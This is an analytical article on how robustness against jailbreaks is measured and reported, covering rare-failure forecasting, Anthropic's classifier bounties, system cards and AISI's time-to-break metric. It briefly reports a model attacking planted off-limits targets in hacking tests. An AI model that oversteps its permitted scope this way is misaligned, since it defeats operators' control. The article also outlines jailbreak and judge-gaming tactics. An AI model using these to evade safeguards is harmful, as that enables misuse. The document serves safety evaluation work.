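1. Measure *p* for each prompt in the test.
2. Convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record floods and similar events, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
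4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one prompt in 100,000.

A straight line on this scale means that whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest *p* shrinks by a constant factor. In this invented example, the power of ten shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of prompts | Typical highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million |
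| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7% |

The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

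Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of the replies to it.

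The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. This was true in these experiments because one language model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues didn't test adversaries who adapt their queries to the model.

The forecast can fail even without an adaptive attacker. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on prompts from real users that a public dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

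Forecasting later failures from a test's highest scores relies on two assumptions. The highest scores must continue along a straight line, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures later. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million belongs to an especially dangerous kind. A test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a service that handles ten billion will receive about a hundred. The line then describes only the safer prompts. Sampling at random from the right distribution does not solve this, because the sample is still too small.

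Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. This cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and only on the kinds of prompt that they later tested.

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities also takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model to make harmful replies more common, sample replies from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no failure 95% of the time.

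This gets around Kaur's boundary for rare replies to a known prompt, because the samples no longer fail at the original rate. It requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also doesn't find the prompts an attacker would choose.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for finding prompts that trigger rare behaviour, without needing the model's parameters. The program generates prompts at random, keeps those with the most extreme replies, explores similar prompts, and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour that occurs about once in 1,000 prompts. With as few as 200 queries, the team estimated how often models write excessively long or repetitive replies.

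The estimates changed substantially when Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts with a different random process. They therefore present the estimates as standardised measurements for comparing models, not as predictions of real use. Like estimates of unseen attack types, these estimates apply only to the process that supplied the examples.

### When a failed search is strong evidence

Failed attacks are still informative despite these limits. Most ciphers have not been proved secure, and people trust them because experts have tried hard to break them and failed. A failed search is strong evidence against a weakness that it would probably have found. To provide such evidence, the attackers need to know the defence, adapt to it, and have at least the access and budget of the attackers the operator is worried about. The positive control also has to show that such a search finds comparable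 weaknesses.

With Kaur's illustrative figures, five failed campaigns would cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, but only if the campaigns are independent. Five teams that all rely on the same published techniques may fail for the same reason, in which case the fifth failure adds little evidence to the first. Failures by teams with different methods are stronger evidence, because an attack that breaks one defence may be useless against another, as Tramer and colleagues found.

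FAR.AI's leaderboard shows both the strength and the limits of a null result. None of its 1,000 randomly assembled attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, while 63 were for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results for the other models serve as positive controls, showing that the attacks and the judge were working. If 1.8% of all possible combinations had been universal for Fable 5, as the sample suggests for Gemini, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in ten million. This is very strong evidence that Fable 5 resists random combinations of these techniques better than Gemini does.

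The same result shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations are universal for Fable 5. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. A random search would need many more attempts to find one, but experts don't search at random, and on Grok 4.5 their attacks were universal far more often than the random ones.

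## How do developers and evaluators word their claims?

Anthropic has reported for several of its defences that testers attacked the system for a stated number of hours and found no universal jailbreak. The first of these was Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of programs that monitor what a user sends to a language model and what the model writes back. They stop the exchange if it appears to involve forbidden information. The name refers to a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects that Anthropic used to generate training examples.

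In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and produces detailed, specific harmful answers. They chose this standard because they worried about novices making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A novice would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a method that worked on one question in ten would be of little use.

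### A bounty and a public demo

For the first test, Anthropic recruited people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimates that 183 took part actively over two months. Each participant had to find a single method that would make the guarded model answer ten questions about such weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was designed and paid more for reports that answered more questions.

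A language model graded each reply against a list of key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. A reply passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a second test, a week-long public demo described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
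| Questions | Ten | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Largest reward | 15,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars |
| Total paid | 95,000 dollars | 55,000 dollars |
| Outcome | No report answered all ten | Four participants answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

No participant got answers to all eight questions in the demo until the sixth day. If it had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported another null result. Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack because the automated judge told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

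The bounty's result depends on how much detail an answer had to contain. At the half-score threshold, nine of the 113 reports answered at least seven of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Their abstract claims only that nobody used a single method to obtain that much detail on most of the questions. The lower threshold probably exaggerates the harm, because many participants gained points by exploiting the judge. Some reworded a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to include many of the listed facts.

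The system in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to release. Anthropic then built a practical version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone. The paper's evidence for this version is that it blocked over 95% of automated attacks. The thousands of hours that people spent on attacks tested the stricter prototype.

### Filling in one claim

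*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to these classifiers. A program that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, which checks each reply together with its prompt. The claim in the abstract is "strong protection against universal jailbreaks" after more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. Most of the other parts of a complete claim are in the body of the paper.

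| Part of the claim | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both classifiers | The scores at which the classifiers escalate or block an exchange |
| Inputs and access | Any prompt, sent through a programming interface, with sample questions and marking guides | How much participants knew about the new design |
| Attacker's goals | Answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The questions |
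| Test of success | Each answer earns at least half the score of a model without safeguards | How often the judge is wrong |
| Budget | About 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to 35,000 dollars | The number of participants, and the uncertainty in the hours |
| Result | No method answered all eight questions, and one answered six or seven | Which of the two it was, and a confidence interval |

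The full claim would read as follows. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, an undisclosed number of bounty participants found no single method that made Claude Sonnet 4.5, guarded by these classifiers, answer all eight undisclosed questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One method got the guarded model to answer six or seven. A language model with an undisclosed error rate judged the answers.

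The result for an earlier version shows why a claim should include who the attackers were. Bounty participants found no method that got that version to answer all eight questions either. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. They thank the UK and US governments' testing institutes and FAR.AI for red teaming "various versions", but do not say whether any of these experts attacked the final one.

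They also compare four generations of the system by how often participants found a "high-risk" attack, one that answered at least six of the eight questions:

| System | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Attacks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
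| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last result the strongest robustness of the four, but it is based on a single attack, which is very little data. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the last system would run from about 0.01 to 2.8 attacks per 100,000 attempts, which includes the rates for the other three. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the rewards for universal attacks and lowering them for attacks that answered fewer questions.

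The paper gives two easily confused figures for effort. The participant who found the high-risk attack on the final version reported spending 30 hours on it, but that figure covers only the person who succeeded. All participants together spent about 1,736 hours. If attacks turned up at a steady rate of one per 1,736 hours, a lone participant would have less than a 2% chance of finding one in 30 hours.

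### Why developers withhold details

Sharma and colleagues say they omitted some details of their method to keep the system secure. The reasoning is clearest for working attacks, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing exact blocking thresholds could also help an attacker stay just below them.

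Security is a weaker reason for leaving out statistics, because an attacker gains little from knowing how many people took part, how often the judge was wrong or how wide a confidence interval is. Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, including what counts as one trial and the procedure's success rate against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur argues that to fill it in, laboratories would mostly be reporting data they already have from running the evaluation.

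Developers can also give sensitive details to selected testers, as Anthropic did when it explained the classifiers' design to the bounty's participants. This makes the test harder to pass, but readers still have to trust the developer's account of the result.

### When one answer is enough

The universal-jailbreak standard excludes an attack that unlocks a single answer. This is reasonable if an attacker needs many answers and has only one method, but attackers can combine methods. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this by combining each participant's reports, and the best participant still answered only six of the ten questions in full detail.

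Each participant's reports were counted separately. Even the hardest question had four successful reports at the half-score threshold, so the reports together contained a passing answer to every question. Those answers are less alarming than they sound because the judge had weaknesses. Still, a claim of "no universal jailbreak" can be true even if a group of attackers obtains an answer to every question.

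The word "universal" also has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues define it in a footnote as bypassing the safeguards on a majority of the questions, but their main result concerns all eight. The high-risk attack on their final system would be universal under the footnote's definition. FAR.AI requires success on more than 75% of requests in a domain, so under its rule the attack would be universal if it worked on seven of the eight questions but not if it worked on six.

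A dispute in June 2026 centered on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a method that can "very broadly" bypass them and unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, but it did not quantify "very broadly."

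According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed restrictions after learning that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that this was a narrow jailbreak and that weaker models could do the same things. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

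The Amazon report did not refute Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because the reported jailbreak was narrow. But a narrow jailbreak can matter a great deal in computer security, where a single unknown flaw in widely used software may be enough for a serious attack. The reported jailbreak could therefore have been dangerous even if Anthropic's claim was true.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks addresses that question more directly. It adds up four scores:

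- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Assessors may raise the level for a narrow technique that produces something exceptionally dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in common software. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 whatever the other scores are.

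A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic gives the example of a model that identifies Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it at the time. The same jailbreak would rate as 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anyone making a claim about how harmful a jailbreak is therefore has to state which other tools were available for comparison.

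Developers and testers can disagree about which model produced an output. Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general public information. Since Fable 5 was redeployed, its blocked requests have gone to an older model, Opus 4.8, so anyone testing it has to check which model produced each answer.

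### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several kinds of robustness test, and their results support different claims.

In one evaluation, OpenAI tested a model on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and hacking, and reported 95% confidence intervals. It named one of the programs that wrote the prompts, GPT-Red, and said half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. It also said it tested the model without the extra safeguards that protect the public service.

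OpenAI warns that attack programs generated these prompts to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. The set is therefore unfair for comparing old and new models. *Path to Astra*, a separate OpenAI announcement, says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prompts in those tests came from the same process, part of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose them.

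A second test used attackers that revised their approach over several messages. OpenAI plots the result against the number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. This measure is much closer to an attacker's situation than an average over single prompts.

In the card's prompt injection results, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Against attacks by GPT-Red, the average defence success rate rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. The company Gray Swan also tested both models with 1,810 attacks that people had submitted to its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold. The two tests count failures differently, which may explain some of the contrast. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker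 like GPT-Red, so the internal GPT-Red test may favour Astra.

Gray Swan's attacks date from the first months of 2026, and OpenAI released Astra in September. The 8.5% figure therefore comes from attacks that worked on older models, not from attacks by someone who had studied Astra.

OpenAI was more cautious about null results in tests of Astra's own conduct. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted easier, off-limits targets in the surrounding software. Sol made a substantial attack on these targets 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. Sol's result serves as a positive control. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI stressed that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

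Anthropic also reports some results by number of attempts, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, but its summaries are less specific. In the executive summary of the Fable 5 card, it reports that the underlying model achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, and in the summary for Sonnet 5, it reports an improvement over Sonnet 4.6. Neither statement gives a rate or a budget, and a model can have the best score on a benchmark while still failing often.

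The card gives counts for jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a public bounty of about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks but no universal one. The card names one outside tester, 10a Labs, which spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards. It does not name another partner, so readers cannot judge that partner's skill or independence.

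*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the outside study of the same model in which fixed disguises almost never worked, describes its test design more clearly. It states the number of harmful requests (7,826), their ten categories and the four families of attack, and its researchers had every apparent success judged again.

### Nine disclosures and one complete fraction

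Kaur reviewed nine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine reports came with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. Google's reports on Gemini and Gemini 1.5 were among the nine, and neither gave both numbers for a harm rate. None of the reports showed how closely the results of related prompts agreed, which a reader needs to know to calculate the effective sample size. The review predates the cards of 2026, and OpenAI's confidence intervals for Astra improve on what Kaur found.

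Only Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives both a numerator and a denominator. The judge considered the model's response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The four cases are prompts, not the individual responses that users receive. If a prompt counted as a case whenever any of its five responses was harmful, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Anthropic could have removed the ambiguity by also reporting the number of harmful responses.

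### Hours of expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given every system the same result. The time its experts needed varied greatly. For biological misuse, it rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

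In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports how long it took to jailbreak models. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In another comparison, a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. If developers had strengthened safeguards only for biology, the claim that "the safeguards take hours to break" would be wrong for most subjects. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards.

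Measuring robustness by expert time accounts for attackers who adapt and doesn't require a list of attack types. But even after a 40-fold improvement, a skilled attacker could still succeed in seven hours, or one working day. The figure also depends on who the experts are, what tools they have and what they learned from earlier systems.

How long a team takes to break a system also depends on luck. If a team breaks a system once, after seven hours, and its chance of success is the same in every hour, the 95% confidence interval for its average time is about 2 to 280 hours. Evaluators can narrow that range by having several teams try independently and by reporting how long the unsuccessful teams spent.

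AISI also works with developers to fix what it finds. AISI reports that its joint red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Once the developer fixes them, the recorded time to break the system applies to an older version, and only a new test can show how long the repaired version withstands attack.

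### From effort to harm

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. For safeguards against misuse, it has to connect the effort of breaking them with the harm that might follow. The invented figures below show how such an argument could work:

1. Without safeguards, 1,000 people a year would try to use the model for a certain kind of attack, and 1% would succeed. That is ten attacks a year.
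2. Red teamers estimate that getting past the safeguards takes 30 hours of skilled work.
3. Only 2% of the 1,000 people could and would do that work, which leaves 20.
4. The developer's monitoring catches three-quarters of them, which leaves five.
5. If 1% of those succeed, the expected number of attacks is 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years.

Red teaming provides only the figure for the second step. The other figures require evidence about attackers' skill and persistence, the quality of monitoring and how much the model helps. The third step is especially fragile because, if somebody publishes a working jailbreak, nearly all 1,000 people can use it, and the expected number of attacks rises to 2.5 a year until the developer fixes the weakness.

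Sharma and colleagues put numbers on part of such an argument for their first bounty. They treated a dangerous project as a series of steps and assumed an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting a partial one. They took the 60% from their best participant, who answered six of the ten questions. If the attacker needed a detailed answer every time, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Their own model suggests that the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude on long projects.

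They call this an illustration, and its main assumption, that the steps are independent and equally difficult, is doubtful. Some questions in the bounty were much easier than others, and a method that answers six questions may answer the same six every time. That method would then be enough for a project that needs only those answers, however many steps it has. An attacker may also find the missing answers elsewhere.

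Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 has the outline of a safety case. The company aimed to ensure that only narrow jailbreaks were easy to find, that universal ones took a great deal of work to find, and that monitoring would detect and stop attacks. It keeps customer data for 30 days for this monitoring. It concluded that the risk was comparable to that of models already in use. The hours testers worked support the claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but they don't show how quickly monitoring would catch an attacker.

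Kaur suggests that if analysts could calculate the most that each piece of evidence can change someone's beliefs, they could reject a safety case that claims more confidence than its combined evidence could justify. Kaur has not worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence in this way, and doubts that the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

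The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, so that they can identify and reduce those risks. One way they can show that they comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. The code does not set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts, so developers have to make their own case that their safeguards are robust enough.
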